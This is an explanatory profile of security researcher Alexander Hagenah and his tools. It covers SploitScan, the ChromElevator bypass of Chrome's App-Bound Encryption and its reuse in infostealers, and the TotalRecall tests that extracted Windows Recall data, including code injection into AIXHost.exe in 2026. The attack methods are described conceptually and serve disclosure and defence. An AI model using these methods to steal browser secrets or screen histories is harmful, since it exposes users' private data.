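# Alexander Hagenah: security career, open-source tools and the TotalRecall tests of Windows Recall

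## Hagenah's career, and what Windows Recall does

Alexander Hagenah is a computer security practitioner based in Switzerland. He works for SIX, the company that operates the Swiss and Spanish stock exchanges, where he built a team that attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. He became publicly known in June 2024, when he released TotalRecall, a small program that targeted Microsoft's Recall feature. Recall frequently saves images of a Windows 11 user's screen and makes them searchable with AI. TotalRecall showed that the preview version kept this record unencrypted. Microsoft pulled the feature from its planned launch and rebuilt it. In 2026 Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, which extracts data from the rebuilt version, and Microsoft replied that the tool showed no vulnerability. He also publishes other free tools, including SploitScan, which looks up known software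 flaws, and a program that tests how well Chrome protects its stored secrets.

### Career before and at SIX

Most of the public information about Hagenah's earlier career comes from one profile, which SIX apparently wrote within a year of hiring him. He told SIX that he had wanted to find ways around security systems since he was 12. He served an apprenticeship as an application developer, and companies and governments later hired him to test their defences. SIX calls this ethical hacking. An ethical hacker uses the same techniques as a criminal, but works for the system's owner and reports security flaws instead of exploiting them.

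He also spent "many years" at what SIX describes as a German-British espionage software company, which it does not name, with intelligence agencies and governments from around the world as his clients. This work fits the "ethical hacker" label less well than SIX suggests, because spying software is normally used to get into devices without their owners' consent. SIX writes only that Hagenah enabled these clients to take "innovative measures in Offensive Cybersecurity". That could mean testing an agency's own networks or building tools for use against other people's, and SIX does not give enough detail to tell which he did.

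In May 2021 he joined SIX to set up an offensive security team, or as he put it, "a gang of hackers". Besides running exchanges, the company completes trades after they are agreed, sells financial data and processes payments. SIX (2026) reports over 4,300 staff and operating income of 1.7 billion Swiss francs for 2025. About 120 financial institutions own it and are also its main customers, so a serious break-in at SIX would be a problem for many banks at once.

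### What the team does

The team is called Cyber Controls, and its most familiar work is penetration testing. Testers attack an application, platform or network as an outsider would, then list the security flaws they find so that the company can decide which to fix first. A test is often finished within a week.

Red teaming instead trains SIX's defenders and tests how they respond to an intruder, played by the red team without warning. The defenders work in the Security Operations Center, which monitors the company's systems and handles incidents. Even when a red team gets in through a known vulnerability, it can learn something valuable, such as that nobody noticed the intrusion. In purple teaming, the attackers and defenders plan the exercise together. According to *Security Is Our Business* (2024), SIX's brochure on its security departments, the team imitates "advanced persistent threats",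 which are well-funded groups that stay inside a network for a long time.

In *Embracing offensive cybersecurity tactics for defense against dynamic threats*, a Help Net Security interview of 11 January 2024, Hagenah explained how he thinks these methods fit together. Automated scanners come first and catch the easy flaws. Regular penetration tests go deeper, red teaming tests the defences under realistic conditions, and purple teaming uses the results to improve them. He called a bug bounty program the "crown jewel" of the strategy. The interview is a fair guide to his views, but it contains no figures or cases from SIX. He also said that a growing number of countries compel organisations to adopt offensive security measures and penalise those that refuse. He mentioned Belgium, Singapore and the United States, but no particular law.

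A bug bounty program pays outside hackers for the flaws they report. SIX traces the idea to the software maker Hunter & Ready, which in the early 1980s offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. SIX launched its own program in 2022 with HackerOne, which runs such programs for many clients and had paid out more than 100 million dollars since 2012. The SIX program was private and at first covered the company's website. It now covers every internet-facing SIX application.

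Hagenah gave three reasons for SIX to pay outsiders through a bounty program when it already employs a team of attackers: outsiders bring different ideas, they vastly outnumber his staff, and the program runs for years, whereas a penetration test ends within days. These arguments about coverage seem sound for systems that anyone on the internet can reach. They are weaker for internal systems, which outsiders cannot attack until the company lets them in, although Hagenah suggested that SIX might extend the program to those too.

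He said companies generally pay between 50 and 10,000 dollars for a previously unknown flaw, and that someone who finds around 100 a year can live comfortably, especially in a cheap country. At those rates, 100 flaws would bring in between 5,000 and 1 million dollars a year.

SIX also takes reports through a form on its website. It asks finders for a detailed description and a proof of concept, a program or demonstration that shows the attack works. It also asks them to give it time to develop and roll out countermeasures before they publish technical details. SIX calls this practice responsible disclosure; it is also commonly called coordinated disclosure. Hagenah therefore knew the practice from the recipient's side before he sent Microsoft his report on the redesigned Recall in 2026.

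### His job title

SIX calls Hagenah "Head Cyber Controls" in both the early profile and the June 2024 brochure. Press reports from April 2026 use a more senior-sounding title. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) calls him "executive director at" SIX, and GeekWire (2026) calls him "executive director of SIX", which a reader could easily take to mean that he runs the company.

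Bjørn Sibbern has been chief executive of SIX since January 2025, and Hagenah is not listed on the company's *Executive Board* page. Hagenah's team, Cyber Controls, is lower in the organisation. *Bitsight Continuous Monitoring & Security Performance Management at SIX Group* (Koch and Berger, 2024), a presentation from May 2024, shows it as one of five units within Corporate Security. Thomas Koch is the company's Chief Security Officer.

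"Executive director" is most likely a job grade. Banks commonly give the title to senior staff who don't sit on any board, and a company owned by banks might well do the same. This is a guess, because neither outlet explains the term. GeekWire is also unreliable on details about him, since the same article dates the first TotalRecall to April 2025, about ten months after its actual release.

### How far to trust the career account

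SIX's profile of Hagenah, its own employee, is promotional. In it, he says the bounty program should help build the company's reputation among the world's best ethical hackers, and he praises SIX for starting "at a much higher level" than he was used to from governments.

Some of it is still easy to accept, because a company knows whom it hired and for what job, and the brochure, the interview and the organisation chart all match the profile's description of the team. There is less evidence for the years before 2021, the period of his boldest claims. He said he had helped to thwart attacks, expose child pornography rings and terrorist networks, and shut down drug and human trafficking. Neither he nor SIX names a case, a date or an agency for any of this. Work for intelligence services seldom leaves a public trace, so the lack of detail does not count against him, but his word is the only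 evidence for these claims. The Recall tests do not depend on them, since he published the code and other people can run it.

### What Recall records, and why

Microsoft designed Recall for people who remember seeing something on their computer but not where they saw it. The user describes it in ordinary words, such as "red barn" (GeekWire's example), and Recall finds the moment when it was on the screen. The early marketing promised a "photographic memory".

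Recall has to save nearly everything in advance because nobody can predict what the user will want later. It captures an image of the screen whenever the screen differs from the last image saved, which can be every few seconds. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then converts the words in the image into searchable text. The image and its text together are called a snapshot. Recall arranges the snapshots on a timeline and keeps a database for searching them by their words or by what the pictures show. All of this happens on the user's computer, and Microsoft says it cannot see the snapshots.

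Recall's record can go back a long way because, unless someone sets a time limit, Recall deletes nothing until the space set aside for snapshots is full, and then it removes the oldest first. That space is 25 gigabytes on a computer with a 256-gigabyte disk and 150 gigabytes on one with a disk of one terabyte or more.

The current version of Recall has a filter, on by default, that prevents it from saving a snapshot when the filter detects material that may be sensitive. Recall also skips private browsing windows in supported browsers and copy-protected films, and it does not record sound or continuous video. Microsoft acknowledges that, even with its website filter, parts of a blocked site can still appear in a snapshot, for example in the browser's history or as content embedded in another page. Filters of this kind can do little about ordinary private content, such as a message from a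 friend or a draft letter to a lawyer, because it may contain nothing that looks like a card number.

Perhaps few people need such a memory. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tested the preview, said it would be great for an overloaded manager trying to find what they were doing on some subject a month ago, but he thought such people were a tiny share of Windows users (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2024, in *1st June 2024*). If he is right, most users would take on the risk of keeping the record and get little benefit from it.

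Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a processor for running AI models locally. The first design was on by default and stored most of its data in readable form, according to a timeline by the technology blogger Vivian Voss. Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch in June, gave testers a redesigned preview in November, and released it generally in April 2025. Users now have to turn it on, and on computers managed by an organisation it is absent unless an administrator allows it. By GeekWire's estimate, fewer than a tenth of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026. That keeps the number of people at risk fairly low for now, but the risk is no lower for someone whose computer holds months of snapshots.

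### Infostealers and same-user code

Attackers are more likely to steal a Recall record with an infostealer than by breaking into a house. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, cookies and other private data from a computer and sends them to an attacker. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website uses to recognise a browser, and with the right one, a thief may get into an account without the password. Criminals can buy infostealers ready-made. The programs work quickly because they look for known kinds of data in known places and don't need to remain on the computer after copying it.

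Recall gives thieves a new target, a record of what was on a victim's screen weeks earlier, which the victim cannot change as they could a stolen password. Willison worried that malware could now target a single file full of valuable information that a thief would previously have had to gather piece by piece.

Beaumont tried this on the preview with an off-the-shelf infostealer. Microsoft's business security product, Defender for Endpoint, detected the malware, but its automatic response took more than ten minutes to start, and by then his Recall data was "already long gone". The trial shows that detecting malware doesn't protect the data if the theft finishes before the response starts, but one trial on a version that Microsoft later replaced is weak evidence of how often Defender would be too slow.

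An infostealer can usually work as same-user code, meaning a program that runs with the ordinary rights of the person logged in, without administrator rights. Windows mostly decides who may open a file by looking at the account. It stops one user from reading another's documents and ordinary users from altering the system. But a desktop program receives the rights of the person who starts it, and Windows will generally let it read whatever that person can read, whether it is a word processor or malware. Programs running under the same account also have considerable access to one another. Microsoft allows this on purpose, as Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains, and antivirus software is among the products that use it.

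The redesigned Recall relies on one of the exceptions, the VBS enclave, a region of memory that Windows isolates by virtualization so that ordinary programs cannot read it. Hagenah's 2026 tool runs as same-user code and collects the data after it leaves the enclave, without breaking into the enclave itself. An attacker can get such code running without a flaw in Windows if the user opens a malicious attachment or installs a program that contains malicious code.

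## The open-source tools Hagenah publishes

Hagenah publishes his code on GitHub under the name xaitax. His tool SploitScan helps defenders decide which flaws to patch first. Its start-up banner shows his real name beside his username, with an email address at primepage.de, his personal site. His Chrome tool, now called ChromElevator, extracts secrets stored by the browser, and several malware sellers have built it into their products.

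Each project on GitHub has a repository, a public folder with its code, documentation and history of changes. Readers can see what a program does, when its author released it and whether he still maintains it, but they learn very little about who runs it or why.

A small script from 2024 finds servers vulnerable to regreSSHion, a flaw in OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to distant machines. The script doesn't attack the servers. It reads the version number each one sends and compares it with a list of vulnerable versions. heise online's *regreSSHion gap* recommended it to administrators when about 4 million of the 24 million SSH servers on the internet were vulnerable. The *CVE-2024-6387_Check* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 457 stars (bookmarks) and 87 forks (personal copies of the code) for the repository. Neither number measures how many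 people have used the script, whether administrators checking their own servers or attackers looking for targets.

### SploitScan

Hagenah released SploitScan on 13 January 2024 to help companies' staff choose which known flaws to patch, because scanners can find far more than staff have time to fix.

The user enters a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number of a publicly known flaw, and SploitScan looks it up in several databases. It fetches the CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, and the EPSS score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. It checks the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have already used. It also searches GitHub and four other collections for public exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. PyPI's *SploitScan* page, in the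 index from which Python users install software, explains how the tool turns all this into a grade:

| Priority | Condition |
|---|---|
| A+ | CISA lists the flaw in KEV, or someone has published an exploit |
| A | Severity of at least 6 and likelihood of at least 0.2 |
| B | Severity of at least 6, likelihood below 0.2 |
| C | Severity below 6, likelihood of at least 0.2 |
| D | Severity below 6 and likelihood below 0.2 |

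The documentation uses the example of CVE-2024-21413, a flaw in Microsoft Outlook that lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer. Its severity score is 9.8, and several people had put exploits for it on GitHub. The exploits alone give it an A+. Without them or a KEV entry, its severity would have placed it in A or B, depending on its likelihood score.

SploitScan gives a flaw an A+ if exploit code for it is public, however low its severity or likelihood of exploitation. A flaw with a severity of 3, a 1% likelihood and public exploit code gets an A+, while one with a severity of 9.8, a 19% likelihood and no public code gets a B. Some posted exploit code doesn't work, and the documentation doesn't mention SploitScan checking it. Users can change the thresholds for grades A to D. Hagenah adapted the grid from an earlier tool, CVE Prioritizer, and extended it to take account of public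 exploits. He evidently thinks that published attack code makes a flaw more urgent, which would also apply to the attack code he publishes himself.

If the user supplies an access key, SploitScan can also send a flaw's details to OpenAI's commercial models and get back a written risk assessment with attack scenarios, advice and a summary for managers. The grade does not depend on this text. In the Outlook example, the generated text first states that attackers need no action from the user, then describes an attack that starts when the user opens or previews an email. It correctly recommends installing Microsoft's patch first, but the rest of its advice (email filtering, staff training, monitoring and backups) would suit almost any flaw in an email program. The sample dates from mid-2024, and a current model would probably do better.

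The changelog lists eleven releases between January and June 2024. Hagenah added the ability to import results from vulnerability scanners, so users do not have to type in identifiers one at a time, and to search data from HackerOne, the company that runs SIX's bug bounty program.

Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, and Debian, the general-purpose system on which Kali is based, both include SploitScan. Kali's *sploitscan* page shows version 0.7.1 in May 2024, and Debian's has the later 0.10.3. Inclusion is a modest endorsement, since it means that a volunteer prepared the package and the distribution accepted it. It also makes the tool easy to install, but does not show how many users have installed it.

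### What App-Bound Encryption was meant to stop

Until mid-2024, Chrome on Windows protected cookies and passwords with the Data Protection API, an encryption service built into Windows. This kept other users of the same computer from reading them, but code running under the same user's account could use the API to decrypt them, as infostealers did.

In July 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption with Chrome 127. It uses a separate service with system-level rights to protect the key to Chrome's encrypted data. When a program requests decryption, the service checks whether the program is Chrome and rejects the request if it isn't. Google started with cookies and planned to add passwords, payment data and other login tokens.

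Google conceded in its announcement that malware could still get around this protection by gaining system privileges or by running its own code inside Chrome. Legitimate programs shouldn't do either, so Google expected antivirus software to detect more attacks. It thought the protection would help most in companies that don't let staff run downloaded files as administrator.

Criminals got around the protection in about two months. BleepingComputer reported in September 2024 that the makers of Meduza, WhiteSnake, Lumma, Vidar and StealC had all added bypasses, and a researcher confirmed that Lumma's worked on Chrome 129, then the newest version.

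### What the Chrome tool showed

Hagenah published his own tool, Chrome-App-Bound-Encryption-Decryption, in October 2024. It got the service that guards Chrome's key to unlock it for another program. The service checks the identity of the requesting program, and the tool showed that an outside program could pass that check. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* reports that he used roughly the same methods that attackers were already exploiting heavily. His release added a working example that anyone could read and run.

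In a reply reprinted in TechRadar's *Google Chrome cookie encryption system can be easily bypassed, experts warn*, Google pointed out that Hagenah's code needed administrator rights and argued that this proved the protection had "successfully elevated the amount of access required" for such a theft. That was a fair answer to the first version of the tool, but it doesn't apply to later ones. Hagenah kept developing the tool and renamed it, and it needs no administrator rights, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *ChromElevator (Chrome App-Bound Encryption Decryption)* page. He had tested it on Chrome 143, sixteen versions after the one that introduced the protection.

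SpecterOps' *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) states that, with App-Bound Encryption, an attacker can no longer use another program running with the user's ordinary rights to steal cookies. That is how the design should work, and it does stop a program that simply requests the key. If ChromElevator's documentation is accurate, a more sophisticated program can still steal them. Google has kept strengthening Chrome, including with further protections against cookie theft from version 136, but Kaspersky says Google's patches have had varying success.

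Google also argued that the protection forces thieves to behave conspicuously, and this argument has held up better. Elastic Security Labs studied five groups of infostealers in autumn 2024 and found their new methods "noisy and detectable" for an organisation with the right monitoring. But attackers who know they are being monitored will try to be less conspicuous, and ChromElevator's documentation advertises features for avoiding security software.

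### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Hagenah released the tool after noticing that other people were finding similar bypasses, according to Rigby's *New Tool Bypasses Google Chrome's New Cookie Encryption System*, a summary of BleepingComputer's report. In the documentation, he calls it a hobby project for education and security research, and a way to learn how Windows works internally. He says he does not intend it to be a fully featured infostealer or a guaranteed way to bypass security software.

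The features for avoiding detection fit this description poorly, because demonstrating that App-Bound Encryption fails doesn't require hiding from antivirus software. They make more sense for a red team, which has to imitate attackers who do hide. Hagenah runs such a team as his day job.

There were two main arguments for publishing ChromElevator. Criminals already had bypasses, so secrecy would mostly have left defenders uninformed. Security teams could also run the tool on a spare machine to test whether their monitoring would detect this kind of theft, which is much safer than testing with real malware.

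The argument that criminals already had bypasses is a weak defence of publishing such tools, because some criminals seem to have got theirs from published code too. Elastic Security Labs concluded that StealC's author had apparently rebuilt ChromeKatz, another public attack tool, inside the malware. It also found that MetaStealer's method resembled code shared on X on 27 September 2024, three days before MetaStealer's makers announced their update.

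There is now plenty of evidence that criminals reuse Hagenah's code in particular. Early on it was only suggestive. In November 2024 SecurityWeek described Glove Stealer, which got around App-Bound Encryption after first obtaining administrator rights. The timing, just weeks after Hagenah's release, fits copying, but it fits independent work equally well. The later cases are much clearer:

- Rapid7's *SantaStealer is Coming to Town* (2025) examined an infostealer that its makers rented out for 175 to 300 dollars a month. Rapid7 judged with "moderate confidence" that the part that breaks into browsers drew heavily on ChromElevator.
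- Kaspersky's *Arkanix Stealer* analysed another rented infostealer, which criminals advertised from October 2025 and abandoned about two months later. It carried ChromElevator unaltered.
- Trend Micro's *New BoryptGrab Stealer Targets Windows Users via Deceptive GitHub Pages* found code from Hagenah's repository in malware that criminals spread through more than a hundred fake GitHub projects. The same malware contained code from a modified copy of his tool.
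- Recorded Future's *TAG-195 Upgrades MaaS Ecosystem with Modular Tools* reported in July 2026 that TAG-195, an established malware seller also known as Golden Chickens, had turned ChromElevator into a component of its own.

The modified copy in BoryptGrab comes from another GitHub user, 00nx. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms' *Chrome App-Bound Encryption Decryption* page, the changes help it evade some detection by Windows Defender and other antivirus products. Hagenah isn't responsible for what 00nx did, but he made it easy by letting anyone copy and alter the code under his licence. A stricter licence would hardly have deterred malware sellers, though.

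The most damaging case for Hagenah is TAG-195. In April 2025, Recorded Future found that the group's infostealer could not get past App-Bound Encryption, even though bypasses had been circulating for more than half a year. The group was experienced, and earlier research had linked its tools to three criminal groups that steal for money. It eventually got past the encryption with a modified version of ChromElevator. It might have found another way, but this is probably as close as anyone will get to evidence that the public code gave a criminal group something it lacked.

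SantaStealer is a similar example from the low end of the market. Rapid7 found most of its stealth features "very basic and amateurish", and its developers had let early versions leak with readable function names. Only the Chrome component had much concealment. eSecurity Planet's *SantaStealer Joins the Naughty List of New Infostealers* describes a wider trend of malware sellers drawing on legitimate open-source projects.

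The evidence leans towards harm, partly because security firms get attention for analysing malware, while a bank that tests its monitoring with ChromElevator and fixes what it missed has no reason to tell anybody. The lack of similar case studies from defenders therefore doesn't mean the tool is useless to them. Deleting ChromElevator also wouldn't restore Chrome's protection. In March 2026 researchers reported that VoidStealer, another rented infostealer, was bypassing App-Bound Encryption with what Kaspersky calls a brand-new method.

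The original release, in October 2024, needed administrator rights and used methods already in circulation, so it probably added little danger. The four clear cases of reuse all involve later releases, named ChromElevator, which needed fewer rights and worked on newer versions of Chrome. An attack tool becomes less useful as the browser changes, and by updating his, Hagenah does maintenance that criminals would otherwise have to do or pay for. Defenders also benefit from a current version, but they could make do with less. Hagenah could have published his findings and advice on detection while giving the working program only to security teams he could identify. That would have been more work for a hobby project, and some copies would probably have leaked, but the program would have been harder to get for people like the makers of Arkanix, who used it unmodified.

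## The 2024 test of the Recall preview

TotalRecall is a much simpler program than ChromElevator, because the Recall preview had almost no protection to break. Hagenah released it on 4 June 2024, two weeks before Microsoft planned to deliver Recall to customers. Three days later Microsoft announced changes to the feature, and within ten days it had dropped the planned launch. Several outlets have since overstated TotalRecall's role by crediting it alone with this reversal.

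### How Hagenah ran an unreleased feature

On 20 May, Microsoft had announced that it would release Recall on 18 June on Copilot+ PCs with ARM processors, the kind used in most phones. Customers could already order these PCs but had not yet received any. A free toolkit called AmperageKit let people try Recall early, either by emulating an ARM machine on their own computer or by renting one on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Hagenah, writing as xaitax (2024) in *TotalRecall*, the program's public documentation, said he chose Azure.

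Hagenah found that the preview kept its record in two places, both inside the user's own folders. A SQLite database held the text that Recall had read from the screen, along with window titles, times and other records of activity. SQLite is a very common format that many free programs can open. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool* (2024) quotes him as saying, "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text." The screen images were in an ordinary folder.

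TotalRecall copies the database and the images to a new folder. It then lists what Recall captured between two dates, searches the text for any word the user chooses, and writes the results to a report. Hagenah wrote that there was "no rocket science" in this. Recall had already done the hard part of searching months of screen images, which is turning them into text.

### What the sample run shows

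Hagenah published the output of one run, a search for the word "password" in the records of 4 and 5 June. TotalRecall found 166 captured windows, 46 images and 32 matches. Cyber Security News reproduced an earlier run, limited to 4 June, with 133 windows, 36 images and 22 matches.

The 32 matches are for the word "password" and do not represent 32 stolen passwords. The word appears on login pages, in settings menus and in news articles, and it presumably appeared quite often on Hagenah's screen while he was writing a program to search for it. The run shows that the search works, but not how many secrets an ordinary person's record would contain, because Hagenah used his own data on a test machine.

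The material Recall failed to leave out provides better evidence on that question. Microsoft warned on its help page that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature*. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who tried an infostealer on the preview, found that Recall kept messages after the user deleted them in WhatsApp, Signal or Teams, or after the apps deleted them automatically at a set time. He reported in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but recorded those in Chrome.

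Theft would also have been quick. Hagenah said that extracting a day's screenshots took two seconds at most, far less than the ten minutes Microsoft's security product needed to respond in Beaumont's trial. The text alone is much smaller than the images. Beaumont's database for several days of work was about 90 kilobytes, while Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, quoted by OSnews, found that a single screenshot took up 500 or 600 kilobytes.

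### Why keeping the data on the device was not enough

In May, Microsoft had responded to privacy concerns by saying that Recall data was "only stored locally". It added that an attacker would have to get hold of the computer, unlock it and sign in, according to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*.

TotalRecall did not contradict the claim about local storage. Nobody showed Recall sending snapshots to Microsoft, and TotalRecall only copied them to another folder on the same machine. The claim about physical access was wrong, though, because a program that can copy a file can usually also send it over the internet. Beaumont had already automated the theft of his own Recall database.

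Disk encryption doesn't help here. Windows generally encrypts the whole drive if the owner signs in with a Microsoft account or turns on BitLocker, its encryption feature. Someone who steals the laptop while it is switched off then gets only scrambled data. Beaumont said this kind of encryption only helps if somebody "comes to your house and physically steals your laptop". Once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for any program running under the owner's account, including malware.

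In a less noticed line of its May statement, which Meyer quoted in full, Microsoft accurately wrote that the security of Recall data "is the same as for anything on the endpoint", meaning the user's computer. This was a problem because Recall's record is much more revealing than most files, and the preview protected it about as well as an ordinary file.

### Whether a thief needed administrator rights

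Each Windows folder has an access control list, which sets who may open it, and the list on Recall's folder was stricter than usual. Many people therefore assumed that a thief would need administrator rights. Malwarebytes still told its readers this on 6 June, although it added that most infostealers obtain those rights anyway.

James Forshaw, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, showed that this assumption was wrong. Access control lists can include entries that admit a program only if it meets an extra condition. Forshaw found a way around the condition on Recall's folder without administrator rights, as siddnb explained in *This Week in Security #6*. Hagenah released TotalRecall 0.3 on 6 June and thanked Forshaw in the changelog. The new version changed the folder's permissions before copying anything. Beaumont had also written that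 reading the database required no administrator rights, but saved the explanation for a later post.

Forshaw's work made the finding considerably more serious because it showed that malware running under the user's own account, as infostealers usually do, could read the database. If only an administrator could have read it, Microsoft could have replied that an attacker with that much access can read nearly everything on the computer anyway.

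The difference matters most in companies that don't give their staff administrator rights. Many home users are administrators of their own PCs, where a program needs only the user's approval at a prompt to get those rights. Beaumont pointed out that Microsoft does not count this prompt as a security boundary, its term for a separation it commits to defending.

### What the test left open

Hagenah tested a preview build on a machine that Microsoft did not officially support, so the finished product might have stored its data differently. That possibility turned out not to matter much, because Microsoft more or less conceded that the database had been readable. When it announced its changes on 7 June, it wrote that "we encrypted the search index database".

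A more serious objection is that the attacker first has to get code onto the machine, which by then is already compromised. *Recall* (2024), a blog post from the days before TotalRecall's release, takes this objection seriously. It starts from the fact that an attacker who gains administrator rights on an ordinary Windows computer already gets the browser history, saved pages and other local data. If Recall only adds more data of this kind, it fits the existing security model and isn't a major concern.

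The author nonetheless concluded that an attacker would get more with Recall than without it. Browsers discard old pages and never save some others, whereas Recall captures the screen methodically and may keep a copy of something the user has since deleted. Recall also violates users' reasonable expectation that a computer records what is on the screen only when they take a screenshot or start a recording. Microsoft could have protected the record even from administrators, as Apple's macOS does with certain folders. Researchers have found ways around Apple's protection over the years, but the author considers it generally effective.

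This seems right, mainly because Recall's record covers the past. Malware that records keystrokes or takes its own screenshots has to be on the computer while the victim is using it. Hagenah's test shows that the extra theft would have taken an attacker almost no effort, but it doesn't measure how much worse off victims would have been.

Some of the risk didn't involve malware. Hagenah warned that employees who used their own laptops for work could still have a huge store of company data in Recall after leaving the company. Beaumont wrote that he could open one user's Recall database from another account on the same computer, which would matter in a shared household.

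### From the first criticism to the withdrawal

Recall faced scrutiny and criticism well before Hagenah published anything. On 22 May, two days after the announcement, the British and Irish data protection authorities said they were asking Microsoft about it. Beaumont's long post, which Willison linked to on 1 June, described the plain-text database, how easily it could be stolen and a website Beaumont had built for searching a stolen copy. He withheld the website and the technical details to give Microsoft time to act. On 3 June Senator Ron Wyden told Politico that Microsoft was building "spyware" into Windows.

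Hagenah set up the TotalRecall repository that same day and released the program the next day. He was less patient than Beaumont, but publishing then put few people at risk because no customer had a Copilot+ PC with months of snapshots. The release is much easier to defend than the later releases of his Chrome tool, which worked on a browser people were already using.

Microsoft announced its changes on 7 June in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), a post it later updated. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, the sign-in system that uses a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before viewing or searching their timeline. Recall would decrypt snapshots only after the user had signed in with Windows Hello, and Microsoft would also encrypt the search database. Microsoft still planned to launch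 Recall on 18 June.

On 13 June Microsoft dropped that date and said Recall would go first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows, and to everyone else later. The more thorough redesign, which put snapshot processing inside a VBS enclave, came in September with Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

### How much of the reversal was Hagenah's doing

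Articles from 2026 tend to focus on Hagenah alone. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft put Recall on hold after Hagenah showed that it had serious weaknesses, and TechSpot writes that his tool prompted the redesign.

Reporters who covered the events in June 2024 credited a wider group of people. The Record's *Microsoft reverses course, makes Recall feature opt-in only after security backlash* described a sustained backlash from security experts and privacy activists, of which TotalRecall was one part. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* named Forshaw and did not mention Hagenah. The headline of Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) uses the plural "researchers".

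Microsoft's June post did not name Hagenah, TotalRecall, Beaumont or Forshaw. The company wrote only that it had "heard a clear signal", and it did not reply when The Record asked about the researchers' work. Its silence is weak evidence, since a company has little reason to advertise a program that embarrassed it. Microsoft did thank Hagenah by name in 2026, after he had privately reported his new findings, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*.

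The changes and their timing suggest that TotalRecall does not deserve all the credit. Encrypting the database addressed the weakness that TotalRecall demonstrated, but Beaumont had described it days earlier. Turning Recall off by default addressed a different complaint, about consent, which Meyer had raised in May. Three days is also very little time to plan new encryption for a product about to ship, so Microsoft may well have started on some of the changes before 4 June.

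The decision of 13 June to delay Recall has an even weaker connection to Hagenah, who by then had published nothing new about Recall for several days. That day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before a US House committee about the company's security failures, chiefly a Chinese break-in to government email accounts. Members also asked him about Recall, which was due to launch in five days. He told them that "we have the time to do this right", and Microsoft announced the delay hours later. TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures* reports that the company did not answer when asked whether the hearing and the delay were connected, but the timing strongly suggests that they were.

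TotalRecall probably made the changes of 7 June come faster or go further. Beaumont had asked readers to take his word for much of what he found, but Hagenah gave them a program they could run, which made the problem very hard for Microsoft to explain away. Still, Beaumont, Forshaw, two regulators and a senator were already involved, so Microsoft would most likely have had to back down without TotalRecall. Beaumont arguably deserves the largest share of the credit, because he had urged Microsoft before TotalRecall existed to "recall Recall", rework it and release it later.

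## The 2026 test of the redesigned Recall and Microsoft's reply

Microsoft brought Recall back ten months after withdrawing it. Hagenah found no flaw in the new encryption, but his second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, could still copy a user's whole record once the user had signed in to Recall. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. Microsoft was probably right by its published criteria for Windows, but Hagenah's findings contradict two things it had told customers about Recall.

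### How the redesign works

Microsoft described the new design in September 2024 and released it to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. Recall stays off unless turned on by the user, who can remove it from Windows.

Once it is on, Recall encrypts its search index and each snapshot, with a separate key for every snapshot. A VBS enclave, which even an administrator's programs cannot read, protects the keys. The keys also depend on the computer's security chip and the owner's Windows Hello identity, so other users of the same PC cannot decrypt the data.

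To see the timeline, the user signs in with Windows Hello, which requires a face or fingerprint at first and accepts a PIN only as a fallback if the sensor breaks. The enclave then decrypts what the user asks for and returns it to the Snapshot Service, a background program outside the enclave. Windows runs this service as a protected process, the same protection it gives antivirus software, which makes it hard for ordinary programs to reach the service's memory.

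The authorization expires after a time, and Recall limits how many requests it will answer, which Microsoft calls "anti-hammering". Microsoft wrote that the expiry "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with a user's sign-in and steal data. Microsoft's own attack team tested the design for months, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

All this defeats the original TotalRecall, which only had to copy readable files. A thief who copies the files now gets encrypted data.

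### What TotalRecall Reloaded does

AIXHost.exe is the Windows process that displays the timeline, so it has to receive decrypted snapshots. It runs outside the enclave, and Hagenah found that it also lacks Protected Process Light (PPL), the protection Microsoft gave the Snapshot Service. Neowin quotes him as writing that it has "no PPL, no AppContainer" and no code integrity enforcement, which would stop the process from loading unapproved code. The lack of an AppContainer sandbox probably matters less, because a sandbox mainly restricts the program inside it.

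A program running as the same user can therefore inject code into AIXHost.exe and request snapshots as if it were the timeline. TotalRecall Reloaded does this without administrator rights. It does not need to break the encryption, because Recall decrypts the data for display.

The tool needs the user to sign in. It can wait for the user to open Recall or trigger the sign-in prompt itself, according to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, which reprints much of Ars Technica's report. Tech Brew adds that the prompt is a genuine Windows one. After the sign-in, the tool can take everything Recall has stored as well as new snapshots, and it can keep running after the user closes Recall.

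Hagenah praised the rest of the design. He called the enclave "rock solid" and told CSO Online that the cryptography was "genuinely well done". In the tool's documentation he compared Recall to a vault with a titanium door and a drywall wall beside it.

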